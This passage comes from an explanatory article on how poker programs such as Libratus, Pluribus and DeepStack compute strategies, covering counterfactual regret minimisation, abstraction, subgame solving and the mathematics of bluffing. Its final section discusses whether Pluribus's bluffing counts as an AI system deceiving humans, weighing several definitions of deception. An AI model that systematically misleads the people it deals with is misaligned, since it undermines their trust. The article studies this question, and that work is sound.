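Researchers have kept improving CFR, mostly by changing how much old regrets count. One variant, CFR+, which Bowling and colleagues used for Cepheus, resets negative regret totals to zero, so an action can come back into use as soon as it starts doing well. Libratus also used CFR+, but only for the strategies it computed during play.

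In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) partly automated the search for variants. They used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and started it from CFR+. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could change how the algorithm accumulates regrets, turns them into a strategy, and averages the strategies. AlphaEvolve ran each new version on four small games and favoured those that ended with low exploitability.

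The best version was less exploitable after 1,000 iterations than all seven human-designed algorithms on 15 of 18 games. It was also complicated. The researchers removed one part after another to see what mattered, and were left with three ideas:

- Leave the first 500 iterations out of the average altogether.
- Forget negative regrets very quickly, multiplying the old total by between a third and a half each time.
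- Count the latest regret a second time when choosing the next strategy, as a guess at what will happen next.

The simplified algorithm came first on 14 of the 18 games. Compared with the original, it was typically about six times as exploitable on the four games used in the search, but about a quarter less exploitable on the other fourteen. Much of the original's complexity had apparently been fitted to the four search games. The 500-iteration delay may also have been fitted, since it is exactly half the length of every test.

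It is too early to say whether these algorithms would produce a better poker program. Li and colleagues have no proof that the algorithms converge, and they report only one run of the search. They tested only games with fewer than 350,000 decision points, while Libratus's simplified game has millions of times as many.

Other work replaces the table with a neural network, which can estimate regrets for situations the program has never visited. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to imitate the newer, discounted variants with a network. The method converged faster than other neural methods that learn only from sampled play, and it played better in a large poker game.

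Neural networks may not need CFR, however. The obvious alternative is a policy gradient method, which plays many games and adjusts the network to make the actions that led to good results more likely. Researchers long assumed that this would fail in games with hidden information, because two such learners can cycle endlessly, like rock-paper-scissors players who keep switching to whatever beats the last throw. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by comparing seven algorithms on five games with millions of decision points each, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Over 7,000 training runs, the three ordinary policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall. The one method based on CFR was not competitive in any of the games.

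Tuning may be part of the explanation. Rudolph and colleagues gave the policy gradient methods a larger bonus for acting randomly than is usual in single-player problems, which discourages them from settling on a predictable strategy. They tried 50 settings for every algorithm, but warn that the losing methods might do better with other settings or longer training. They tested only one neural version of CFR, did not test any poker games, and do not regard their hypothesis as established.

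If the result holds up, near-equilibrium play does not require an algorithm designed to find equilibria. CFR would still be useful for games whose strategies fit in a table. Rudolph and colleagues used a table-based version of it to compute the near-equilibrium opponents for their comparison.

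## Simplifying the game and searching during play

Heads-up no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many for CFR to visit even once. Libratus therefore worked in two stages. Before the match, it computed a blueprint for a simplified game with about 10^12 decision points. During each hand, it computed a more detailed strategy for the part of the real game that the players had reached. Pluribus also worked in two stages, but it needed a kind of search that took less computation because a six-player hand has too many possible continuations to analyse to the end.

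### Grouping similar bets and hands

Researchers call the simplified game an abstraction. Action abstraction leaves out most bet sizes, since a bet of $101 is hardly different from a bet of $100. Most of the sizes in Libratus's abstraction were simple fractions or multiples of the pot, which Brown and Sandholm chose based on the bets of the best earlier programs. An optimisation algorithm picked some of the sizes for the start of the hand. The abstraction included more sizes for the opponent than for Libratus, because Libratus could limit itself to a few sizes but had to respond to any size the opponent chose. Pluribus considered between one and 14 sizes, depending on the situation.

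Card abstraction groups similar hands so that the program plays every hand in a group the same way. Libratus distinguished all hands in the first two betting rounds. For the third round, an algorithm sorted 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million groups, or about 22 per group. For the fourth, it sorted 2.4 billion hands into 1.25 million groups, or nearly 2,000 per group.

A program might group a king-high flush with a queen-high flush and use one strategy for both. The best play is usually the same for both hands, but among experts the difference can decide who wins. Grouping also interferes with training, because the shared strategy becomes a compromise between hands that should be played differently, including some that a good player would have folded much earlier. Libratus skipped actions with very negative regret to save time, and this also reduced the interference, because hands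 that never reach a situation in real play stopped affecting the strategy for it.

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, measured how exploitable a blueprint is when it groups situations together. They used a version of hold'em that ends after the second betting round, which is small enough for a computer to find the worst-case opponent exactly. For each sequence of bets, a player can be in about 1.29 million situations after the flop. A blueprint that sorted these into 200 groups was exploitable for 284 mbb/game, compared with 165 for 2,000 groups and 41 for 30,000. Even the blueprint with 30,000 groups, or only about 43 situations per group, could lose almost as much to a worst-case opponent as a very good professional hopes to win.

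In the last two rounds, Libratus therefore worked out its strategy during play and used its blueprint only to estimate how much each hand was worth.

### Why part of the game cannot be solved alone

A chess program can start from the current position and ignore how the players got there. But in a game with hidden information, the best strategy from a given point can depend on what would have happened if a player had acted differently earlier.

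Brown and Sandholm show this with a game called Coin Toss. A coin lands Heads or Tails, and only Player 1 sees it. Player 1 can sell the coin, which on average earns $0.50 if it is Heads and loses $0.50 if it is Tails. Player 1 can instead play, and Player 2 then guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

If Player 2 always guesses Heads when Player 1 plays, Player 1 can sell every Heads for $0.50 and win $1 by playing every Tails, which averages $0.75. If Player 2 always guesses Tails, Player 1 can average $0.25. Player 2's best strategy is to guess Heads a quarter of the time and Tails three-quarters of the time. Player 1 then averages the same by playing as by selling, $0.50 with Heads and −$0.50 with Tails, for an overall average of zero.

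Swapping the sale prices, so that Tails sells at a profit and Heads at a loss, does not change the rules of the guessing stage, but Player 2 should now guess Heads three-quarters of the time. Player 2 therefore needs to know what the coin would have sold for, even though Player 1 did not sell it.

In poker research, a subgame contains every state that fits the shared cards and the bets so far, whatever private cards the players hold. How often a player should call a bet in one subgame depends on what the opponent could have earned with each hand by playing differently and reaching another subgame.

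### Unsafe and safe subgame solving

One shortcut is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint up to this point. Suppose that in a blueprint for Coin Toss, Player 1 plays three-quarters of the time with Heads and half the time with Tails. When Player 1 plays, there is a 60% chance that the coin is Heads, so Player 2's best reply is to always guess Heads. But if Player 1 expects this, they can sell whenever the coin is Heads and play only when it is Tails. Researchers call this shortcut unsafe subgame solving because the result can be much worse than the blueprint.

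Safe subgame solving protects against an opponent who has departed from the blueprint. To find a safe strategy, Libratus solved an augmented subgame, which adds an extra choice at the start:

1. The computer deals the opponent a random hand. It deals the program a hand from the program's range, which it calculates from how the program has played so far.
2. The opponent looks at their hand and either enters the subgame or takes an alternative payoff, which ends the game at once. The alternative payoff is an estimate of what that hand is worth to the opponent in this part of the game.
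3. If the opponent enters, both sides play to the end of the hand, this time without any grouping of cards.

The program solves this game with CFR+, keeps its own strategy and discards the opponent's. A strategy that does well against the opponent's likely hands but very badly against some others is not a solution, because the opponent would enter with those other hands.

The result depends on the alternative payoffs. Early methods used the most that the opponent could earn with each hand against the blueprint, which guarantees that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. In Brown and Sandholm's blueprint for Coin Toss, Player 2 guesses Heads half the time, guesses Tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise gives up and pays $1. If Player 1 plays against this strategy, they earn an average of $0 with Heads and $0.50 with Tails, so those are the alternative payoffs. Maxmargin,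 one safe method, has Player 2 guess Heads five-eighths of the time, which lowers both amounts by $0.25.

This is better than the blueprint, but still far from the best strategy. Libratus instead used estimates of what each hand would earn if the program played the subgame as well as possible. In Coin Toss the correct values are $0.50 and −$0.50, and using them as the alternative payoffs gives exactly the right answer:

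| How Player 2 replies when Player 1 plays | Heads | Tails | Gives up | Most Player 1 can average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | 0 | 0 | $0.75 |
| Safe solving, payoffs from the blueprint | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | $0.375 |
| Safe solving, accurate estimates | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | $0 |

A poker program does not have the correct values, but it can estimate them surprisingly well from a rough blueprint. In the two-round version of hold'em, the second player wins about 37 mbb/game with perfect play on both sides. Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction only 0.02% of the size of that game. A perfect opponent could beat the resulting strategy for the first player by 112 mbb/game, about three times what the first player would lose with perfect play. Yet the same abstraction gave an estimate of 35 mbb/game for the second player's advantage, which is close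 to the true value.

### How much the estimates can cost

Let s* be the least exploitable strategy the program could have by changing only its play in the subgames. If every estimate is within Δ of what the opponent's hand would really earn against s*, then

exploitability of the new strategy ≤ exploitability of s* + 2Δ

The proof uses the fact that the program could play s*, in which case no hand would earn the opponent more than Δ above its alternative payoff. The method chooses the strategy with the best worst-case result across the opponent's hands, so its solution also stays within this limit. Each alternative payoff is itself at most Δ too high, so the two amounts add up to at most 2Δ.

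The bound compares the new strategy with s*, not with the blueprint. If the estimates are poor, the new strategy can be more exploitable than the blueprint, so "safe" has a weaker meaning here than in the earlier methods. Brown and Sandholm also note that the theorem requires the program to find the strategy with the best worst case, which it can do if nothing in the subgame is simplified. Libratus's subgames left out many bet sizes, so the theorem does not automatically cover them.

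Libratus also took account of mistakes the opponent must already have made. A seven and a two of different suits is the worst starting hand, and a good player folds it at once, so an opponent who still holds it in the third round has already made a mistake by not folding. The program can let that hand win slightly more in the subgame, as long as folding at the start would still have been better. It raises the hand's alternative payoff by the size of the earlier mistake, which leaves it free to defend better against hands the opponent is more likely to hold. The allowance has to be divided among all the subgames the opponent might reach, since using it in full in each one could make the original mistake profitable.

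An augmented subgame can have several solutions, some better than others. With the strictest alternative payoffs, the blueprint itself can be a solution, even if it includes obvious errors such as giving up in Coin Toss. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) addresses this problem with refinements, which are extra conditions that rule out some equilibria. It also describes a newer approach for games with a lot of hidden information, in which the program considers only some of the states that fit what both players have seen.

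### Tests in small games

Brown and Sandholm compared the methods in three cut-down poker games with two bet sizes. The program used subgame solving once, on reaching the last betting round. The table gives the exploitability of each strategy in mbb/game:

| | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
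| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Safe solving cut exploitability to less than a quarter of the blueprint's in every game. Unsafe solving did best in the small game, but in the large two-round game it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint. This failure would have been hard to predict, because unsafe solving reduced exploitability from 165 to 38 in the same game when Brown and Sandholm used a coarser blueprint, with 2,000 groups of hands instead of 30,000.

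The safe method in the table uses estimates, so it gives up the strict guarantee. This brought a large improvement in practice, since a version that kept the guarantee reached only about 234 in the three-round game.

Treating the estimates as exact can also make the program reject a better strategy. Suppose the estimates are 1 for one of the opponent's hands and 10 for another. A strategy that holds these hands to 0.99 and 9.99 meets both targets, but the basic method rejects one that holds them to 1.01 and 0 because it narrowly misses the first. The rejected strategy is clearly the better choice if the estimates might be slightly wrong. Brown and Sandholm dealt with this by drawing the alternative payoffs at random from a spread of values around each estimate. In the large two-round game, this reduced exploitability from 30 to about 11.

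Despite the risk, Libratus used unsafe solving when a hand first reached the third betting round. Unsafe solving often works well and needs less precomputed information than safe solving. Libratus used safe solving for every later decision in the hand.

### Bets outside the abstraction

An opponent can make bets that the abstraction leaves out. Earlier programs rounded such a bet to a nearby size and responded to that size instead. Rounding $101 to $100 does little harm, but rounding $150 to $100 or $200 can lose money. If the program treats the bet as $100, it will call too often, and the opponent can bet $150 with strong hands. If it treats the bet as $200, it will fold too often, and the opponent can bluff more cheaply.

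From the third round on, Libratus solved a new subgame that included the exact bet each time the opponent bet. It set the alternative payoff for each hand to the best the opponent could have done with a bet already in the abstraction. This was meant to keep any hand from gaining through an unusual bet size. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving because each new subgame lies inside the previous one.

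One test of nested solving used a two-round game with bets of half the pot, three-quarters of the pot and the full pot. The program's abstraction left out the three-quarter-pot bet, but the opponent could still use it. With the best available rounding method, the program was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/game, about twice what a player loses by folding every hand. Nested safe solving reduced this to 119 mbb/game, and nested unsafe solving reduced it to 148.

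Libratus also used its search to make its bets harder for the professionals to prepare for. When it first solved a subgame in a hand, it raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random percentage of up to 8%.

### Overnight repairs

In the first two betting rounds, Libratus mostly played from the blueprint and rounded the opponent's bets to sizes in the abstraction. The blueprint distinguished every hand in those rounds, and so much of the game remained that a search during play would also have had to simplify it heavily. The abstraction included many bet sizes for the early rounds, so rounding errors were usually small, but opponents could look for the largest gaps between sizes.

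The self-improver filled in these gaps during the match. Each day it counted the first-round bet sizes that the four professionals had used, combining the counts for all four. It then chose three sizes, favouring those that were common and far from any size in the abstraction. Brown and Sandholm set the number at three because the available computers could handle only about that many in 24 hours. Overnight, a supercomputer calculated a strategy for responding to each size, much as in subgame solving. If a calculation had converged well enough by morning, Libratus added the new branch to its blueprint.

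These calculations usually let the simulated opponent choose a standard bet size as well as the new one, so that the answer would not depend on the opponent always choosing the new size. Sometimes the self-improver left out the standard size. That is riskier, and the makers concede that it could be seen as exploitative, so Libratus used those answers only against an opponent who chose the new size most of the time. The other answers worked against any opponent. The professionals' bets determined which gaps the computer filled first, and the answers came from the same kind of equilibrium calculation as the rest of the strategy.

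### Tests against the previous champion

Brown and Sandholm added Libratus's components step by step and played each version against Baby Tartanian8, their 2016 competition winner. The margins of error are 95% confidence intervals:

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint without its rarest actions | 18 ± 21 |
| Nested solving, using only bet sizes Baby Tartanian8 knew | 59 ± 28 |
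| Full nested solving | 63 ± 28 |

The blueprint alone was about as strong as the old champion. Removing the actions it rarely used, many of which were left over from unfinished training, seemed to help, but the interval for the result still includes zero. Removing them also makes a strategy more predictable and so more exploitable. The full Libratus did not do this in the last two rounds.

Search during play produced the clear wins. In the third test, Brown and Sandholm restricted Libratus to bet sizes in Baby Tartanian8's abstraction, so that it could not win by causing rounding errors. It still beat Baby Tartanian8 by 59 mbb/game, whereas Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs in the competition by only 12 and 24 mbb/game. The results for the last two versions of Libratus are too close to tell which is stronger.

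These matches did not include the self-improver, and nobody has measured how much it contributed against the professionals. They also provide little evidence about exploitability, because Baby Tartanian8 played a fixed strategy and could not look for weaknesses. That evidence comes from the small games.

### Searching only part of the way

Libratus always searched to the end of the hand, which was feasible only once the hand was half over. The remaining game grows exponentially with the number of players, so Pluribus had to stop its search at an earlier point in the hand.

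Chess programs routinely search during play. They look some number of moves ahead and estimate the value of each position where the search stops, called a leaf. In poker, a leaf has no fixed value, because it depends on how the players would have acted before reaching the leaf if they had held other hands.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the problem if Player 1 moves first but keeps the move secret. Suppose Player 1 searches one move ahead and assumes that Player 2 will play the equilibrium strategy. Rock, Paper and Scissors all lead to a leaf with a value of zero, so always throwing Rock looks as good as any other strategy. But Player 2 could respond by always throwing Paper, and Rock's true value would then be −1.

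*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) uses a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which any round with Scissors in it counts double. The equilibrium is to throw Rock and Paper 40% of the time each and Scissors 20% of the time. The three leaf values are again all zero, so the search cannot work out those percentages from them.

The solution is to let the opponent choose a strategy for the rest of the game at each leaf. In this example, the opponent could choose among always Rock, always Paper and always Scissors. The opponent must make the same choice in all states they cannot tell apart, so the choice cannot depend on Player 1's secret move. If Player 1 favours Rock, the opponent chooses Paper. Player 1 can avoid losing on average only by using the 40–40–20 mix, so the search now finds it.

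Poker has far too many possible strategies to offer them all, so Pluribus offered each player four. These were the blueprint and three versions of it, each biased towards one action: folding, calling or raising. In the 2018 paper, Brown and colleagues made the folding version by multiplying the blueprint's probability of folding by ten and rescaling. If the blueprint folded 10% of the time, called 60% and raised 30%, the new version would fold about 53% of the time, call 32% and raise 16%. If the blueprint were an exact equilibrium, a player would be indifferent between the actions it mixes. The biased version would then earn just as much against the blueprint, so a sensible opponent might play it.

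The opponent chooses separately at each leaf, so four options are less restrictive than they sound. With ten options and 100 distinguishable leaves, there are 10^100 combinations. For two-player zero-sum games, Brown and colleagues prove that with enough options, the solution to the shortened game is part of an equilibrium of the full one. Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, describe the choices as preventing overly optimistic estimates of what comes after the search stops.

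In a test with an unexpected bet, a search with one value per leaf did worse than rounding the bet. With 16 values, it did almost as well as if the abstraction had included the bet, and the subgame was about 10,000 times smaller than one that continued to the end of the hand.

Brown and colleagues then built a heads-up program called Modicum, which played on a four-core processor and needed 700 core hours of preparation, compared with about two million for Baby Tartanian8. Modicum's blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 57 mbb/game. Adding a search with one value per leaf cut the loss to 10. With several values per leaf, Modicum won by 6, with a 95% margin of error of 5.

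Brown and Sandholm (2019) estimate in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that stopping the search early reduced the computing power and memory Pluribus needed by at least five orders of magnitude. They call it the most important of the improvements that made six-player poker possible. They also let every player in Pluribus, including the one doing the search, choose a strategy at the leaves. In Modicum, only the opponent could choose, and this extra power made the program play too defensively.

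Pluribus followed its blueprint in the first betting round unless an opponent's bet was far from any size the blueprint contained. In later rounds it searched at every decision. It used a modified form of unsafe solving that always started from the beginning of the current betting round, kept the program's own earlier choices in that round fixed, and allowed opponents to have played differently from the blueprint at any point since the round began. This makes the method harder to exploit than ordinary unsafe solving but does not guarantee safety. A single search took between 1 and 33 seconds on two processors, whereas Libratus used 100 processors.

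### DeepStack's learned values

DeepStack also stops its search early, but handles leaf values differently. A leaf has a fixed value only when both players' ranges are known. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the value is −1 if Player 1 is certain to have thrown Rock, and 0 if all three throws are equally likely. DeepStack therefore uses a neural network that takes both ranges, the shared cards and the pot size, and estimates the value of every hand each player could hold.

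The researchers trained the network on ten million random situations after the turn card, each of which they had solved. They then trained a second network on a million situations after the flop, using the first to supply values for the later part of the hand. The ranges were also random, so the training did not rely on human games.

DeepStack solves the game afresh each time it has to act, without a blueprint, and throws the strategy away afterwards. It keeps only its own range and a value for each hand the opponent might hold. Those values serve the same purpose as Libratus's alternative payoffs. Looking at most four actions ahead reduces the problem from 10^160 decision points to 10^17, and considering only a few bet sizes reduces it to about 10^7, which one graphics card can handle in under five seconds.

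*DeepStack* includes a proof that exploitability falls towards zero as the network becomes more accurate and the program runs more iterations of CFR. The proof assumes that no bet sizes are left out, so it does not cover the program as it played. *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2018) points out that wrong network predictions could make the strategy highly exploitable. Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019), in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, tested the same approach in three games and found that exploitability was low only when the network's values were close to optimal. They also show that DeepStack's learned values and Pluribus's choice of strategies fit into one mathematical framework.

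In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack, which won by 492 mbb/game. Eleven finished the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. DeepStack's opponents were not heads-up specialists and only the top three could win a prize, so the large margin does not mean that DeepStack was stronger than Libratus. Brown and Sandholm add that nobody has shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs.

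The learned values also take a lot of computation. Brown and colleagues estimated that DeepStack's training took over a million core hours, more than a thousand times as many as Modicum's preparation. Since the ranges change whenever the strategy does, DeepStack has to run the network again on every iteration of the search, while Modicum calculates each leaf's values once. However, DeepStack does not need a blueprint that is already close to an equilibrium. Extending its method to six players would be harder still, because the network would need to take every player's range into account.

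### A plan for every hand

Pluribus cannot choose well by considering only the cards it holds, because how much a bet earns depends on which other hands it would also bet. For example, if it bet in a given situation only when it held the best possible hand, its opponents could fold every time, and it would win very little with that hand.

Pluribus therefore keeps track of its own range, which covers 1,176 possible pairs of cards after the flop. The search then produces a strategy for all the pairs together, taking into account that opponents can respond to its whole pattern of bets without seeing its cards.

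Brown and Sandholm explain that Pluribus completes its plan before using the hand it was dealt, so the calculation is the same for any hand. It then draws an action at random from the probabilities the plan gives for its actual hand.

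## Bluffing, and whether it is deception

Pluribus bluffs when it holds a weak hand and its random draw selects a large bet. Pluribus and Libratus both learned to bluff through self-play, because betting only with strong hands wins too little. Nobody programmed them to do it. Kuhn poker, the three-card game used earlier to explain CFR, is small enough to show why bluffing arises and how often a player should bluff.

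### Bluffing with three cards

As before, each player puts in one chip, and the only possible bet is one more. Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), noted that people usually thought of bluffing as psychological and therefore out of reach of mathematics. He then found every equilibrium of the game. In one of them, the players act as follows:

| Card | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
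| King | Always bets | Always bets or calls |
| Queen | Passes, then calls a bet two times in three | Calls a bet one time in three, and passes after a pass |
| Jack | Bets one time in three, otherwise passes and folds to a bet | Folds to a bet, and bets one time in three after a pass |

Suppose Player 2 holds the Queen and Player 1 bets. Player 1 was equally likely to get the King or the Jack, but bets the King three times as often as the Jack, so the chance that Player 1 holds the King is 3/4. Calling loses two chips three times in four and wins two chips one time in four, for an average loss of one chip. Folding also loses one chip, so Player 2 is indifferent between the two.

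Player 1 is also indifferent between betting and passing when holding the Jack. Passing always loses one chip. Betting loses two chips if Player 2 has the King. If Player 2 has the Queen, betting loses two chips one time in three and wins one chip two times in three, which averages zero. Averaged over both cards, betting also loses one chip.

The bluff therefore earns nothing extra in the hand where it happens. It pays because it stops Player 2 from folding the Queen every time, which would let Player 2 avoid paying off the King. The next table shows what happens if Player 1 changes only how often they bet the Jack, and Player 2 responds as well as possible:

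| How often Player 1 bets the Jack | Share of Player 1's bets that are bluffs | Player 2's best reply with the Queen | Player 1's average result, in chips per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | Fold | −1/9 |
| One time in three | 1/4 | Either | −1/18 |
| Always | 1/2 | Call | −5/18 |

Player 1 loses slightly even with perfect play, because acting first is a disadvantage in this game. Never bluffing doubles the loss, and always bluffing makes it five times as large.

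Player 1 has other equilibrium strategies, all of which involve betting the Jack a third as often as the King. At one extreme, Player 1 never bluffs, but must also pass with the King and hope to call a bet. Player 2 has only one equilibrium strategy, and it includes bluffing with the Jack.

Bluffing disappears if the bet is twice the ante. A player who bluffs with the Jack then loses three chips against the King, and wins one chip against the Queen if the opponent always folds it. Even in this best case, the bluff loses one chip on average, which is no better than giving up.

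### How many bets should be bluffs

The same reasoning gives a general formula for the last betting round. Let P be the pot before the bet and B the size of the bet. An opponent whose hand can beat only a bluff has to pay B for a chance to win P + B. If a share q of the bets are bluffs, calling and folding earn the same when

q × (P + B) = (1 − q) × B, which gives q = B / (P + 2B)

In Kuhn poker the pot is two chips and the bet is one, so q, the share of bets that are bluffs, is 1/4. It is 1/3 for a bet the size of the pot and 2/5 for a bet of twice the pot. A larger bet allows a larger share of bluffs because the opponent has to risk more to win the same pot, but q stays below 1/2 for any bet size.

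The same calculation from the bluffer's side gives the opponent's calling rate. A bluff risks B to win P, so it breaks even if the opponent calls with probability P / (P + B). For a pot-sized bet, that is half the time. Friedman (1971), in *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*, gives the example of a player who has a winning hand a quarter of the time and can bet the size of the pot. This player should bluff with one in six losing hands. Bluffs are then an eighth of all hands and winning hands are a quarter, so a third of the bets are bluffs.

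John von Neumann derived bluffing from game theory before Kuhn did, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, his 1944 book with Oskar Morgenstern. In his model, each player's hand is a random number between 0 and 1. Player 1 either bets a fixed amount or checks. If Player 1 checks, the higher number wins the pot. *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* gives a simpler derivation of his solution. Chris Ferguson, who later played against five copies of Pluribus, wrote the paper with his father Tom, a mathematician.

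With a pot-sized bet, Player 1 should bet the best two-ninths of hands and the worst ninth, and check everything in between. A third of the bets are again bluffs. Player 1 bluffs with the very worst hands because a middling hand can still win if both players show their cards, and betting it would waste that chance. Each hand in this model is either always a bluff or never one, so bluffing involves no randomness. Norman shows in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* that von Neumann's equilibrium no longer exists when Player 1 can choose among many bet sizes, but that a modified version does, in which Player 1 bluffs at random with low hands.

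Players should bluff more when more betting rounds remain. In *The Endgame in Poker*, Ferguson and Ferguson analyse a game with two rounds of pot-sized bets, in which Player 1 knows from the start whether they have the winning hand. As long as winning hands are not too common, Player 1 should make five bluffs in the first round for every four bets with a winning hand. If Player 2 calls, Player 1 should continue with only two-fifths of the bluffs, so that bluffs make up the usual third of bets in the second round.

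No formula like this covers full no-limit hold'em, so Libratus and Pluribus had to find their bluffing frequencies by computation.

### The claim that Pluribus learned to deceive

In their survey *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues (2023) include Pluribus among AI systems that have learned to deceive humans. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. They deliberately leave open whether AI systems have beliefs or goals. They argue that the important question for managing risk is whether a system regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human.

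Park and colleagues' evidence about Pluribus is one hand from a video of its match against five professionals. Pluribus did not have the best cards, but it made a large bet that would usually signal a strong hand, and the other players folded. Park and colleagues add that the ability to bluff helped Pluribus become the first AI system with superhuman performance in heads-up no-limit hold'em. That is a mistake, since the heads-up program was Libratus.

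Neither the mistake nor the small amount of evidence affects their argument. A single hand cannot show that Pluribus bluffs systematically, but the way it computes its strategy leaves no doubt that it does. It is harder to tell whether its opponents formed false beliefs, because the video shows only that they folded, and a player can fold without being deceived. In the Kuhn equilibrium, Player 2 folds the Queen two times in three while knowing exactly how likely a bluff is.

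Whether bluffing counts as deception matters because Park and colleagues want regulators to treat any AI system capable of deception as high-risk or unacceptable-risk by default. They reject an exemption for systems that only play games, arguing that the research behind such systems could later contribute to deceptive products.

### Correct odds and misleading bets

An opponent who knows the strategy also knows the odds that any bet is a bluff. If Player 2 holds the Queen and sees 100 bets, about 75 will come from the King and 25 from the Jack, as Player 2 expects. Some economists conclude that there is no deception in equilibrium. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, for example, describe deception as causing and exploiting false beliefs, which they regard as incompatible with standard equilibrium analysis.

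Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, disagrees with them. Under his definition, a message is deceptive if another available message would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. This can be true even if the receiver is perfectly rational and knows the sender's strategy. One of Sobel's examples has the same structure as the Kuhn equilibrium. The sender always sends one message in the first of two states, and chooses at random between that message and another in the second.

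When Player 1 bets with the Jack against the Queen, the probability Player 2 assigns to the King rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If Player 1 had passed, Player 2 would have known that Player 1 held the Jack, because Player 1 always bets the King. The bet is therefore deceptive in Sobel's sense. Player 2 knows that some bets will mislead them, but cannot tell which ones.

The bluff misleads Player 2 only if Player 2 holds the Queen. If Player 2 holds the King, Player 1 must have the Queen or the Jack and never bets the Queen, so a bet reveals the Jack.

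Player 1's strategy as a whole also gives away more than it hides. Consider all the hands in which Player 2 holds the Queen:

| What happens | How often | Player 2's probability for the true card afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 bets the King | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Player 1 passes with the Jack | 1/3 | 1 |
| Player 1 bets the Jack | 1/6 | 1/4 |

On average, the probability that Player 2 assigns to the true card rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Both sides of the argument are therefore partly right, because the bluff misleads Player 2 in the hand where it happens, but Player 1 does not need Player 2 to be wrong about the strategy.

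The professionals who played Pluribus did not know its probabilities, so some of them may have held a false belief, in the ordinary sense, about how often it bluffed. They could have guessed too low or too high, and the program was not designed to push their guesses either way. Unlike most tricks, the bluffs in a two-player equilibrium strategy still work when the opponent knows the strategy.

### Definitions based on signals

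Sobel's definition is one of a family based on how a signal changes the receiver's beliefs, regardless of what the sender intended. Biologists and philosophers developed much of this approach to cover animals that mislead others without being able to intend it. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title as the one by Park and colleagues, also bases its definition on research into animal signals.

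The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave an influential definition in 2010. He calls a signal misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense, compared with what would have happened if the receiver had known the truth. A bluff against the Queen meets every condition. It lowers the probability of the Jack, the card the bluffer actually holds, from 1/2 to 1/4. If Player 2 knew the truth, they would call and win two chips, but in equilibrium they break even on average against the bluff.

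Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, think Skyrms's definition covers too much. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third cup and find nothing. The probability for each of the other two cups rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is empty, so under Skyrms's definition the evidence misled you, even though you learned something. Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation*, raises the related problem that the definition counts some perfectly cooperative signalling as deception.

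Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal is misleading if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Experts disagree about how to measure accuracy when there are three or more possibilities. With only two, any drop in the probability of the true one makes the beliefs less accurate. A player with the Queen considers only two possibilities, so the bluff is misleading by this standard as well.

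Fallis and Lewis also require that the sender benefit in a way that explains why the misleading signal is no accident. They accept that a signal can meet this requirement by being part of an equilibrium strategy, and in one of their own examples of deception, the signal earns the sender no more than the alternative would. Similarly, bluffing with the Jack in Kuhn poker earns the same as passing, but the player benefits from a strategy that includes bluffs. A player who always bets the King and never bluffs loses twice as much against a good opponent as one who plays an equilibrium strategy.

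They illustrate a strange consequence of their view with fireflies. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signals of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Once the males' responses have adapted, the signal raises the probability that each kind of female is nearby by the same proportion. It rules out only that neither is nearby, so Fallis and Lewis conclude that it does not mislead the male. In another paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they give a different account of what signals mean, under which this kind of mimicry counts as deception.

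By the first account, a poker player who always bluffed would not be deceiving an informed opponent. If Player 1 bet every Jack as well as every King, a bet would leave the odds at 1/2, and Player 2 would learn nothing from it. Bluffing one time in three misleads Player 2, because Player 1 bets with the King often enough to make a bet look strong.

Two other definitions that Fallis and Lewis discuss give different results. Peter Godfrey-Smith counts a use of a signal as deceptive if receivers would stop responding the same way once it became more common. A bluff fits this definition, since Player 2 would always call with the Queen if Player 1 bet the Jack more than a third of the time. Gregory McWhirter defines deception as using a signal differently from how senders in general use it, and benefiting from the difference. By that definition, whether Pluribus deceived the professionals depends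 on whether it bluffed more or less often in particular situations than their usual opponents did.

### Definitions based on intention

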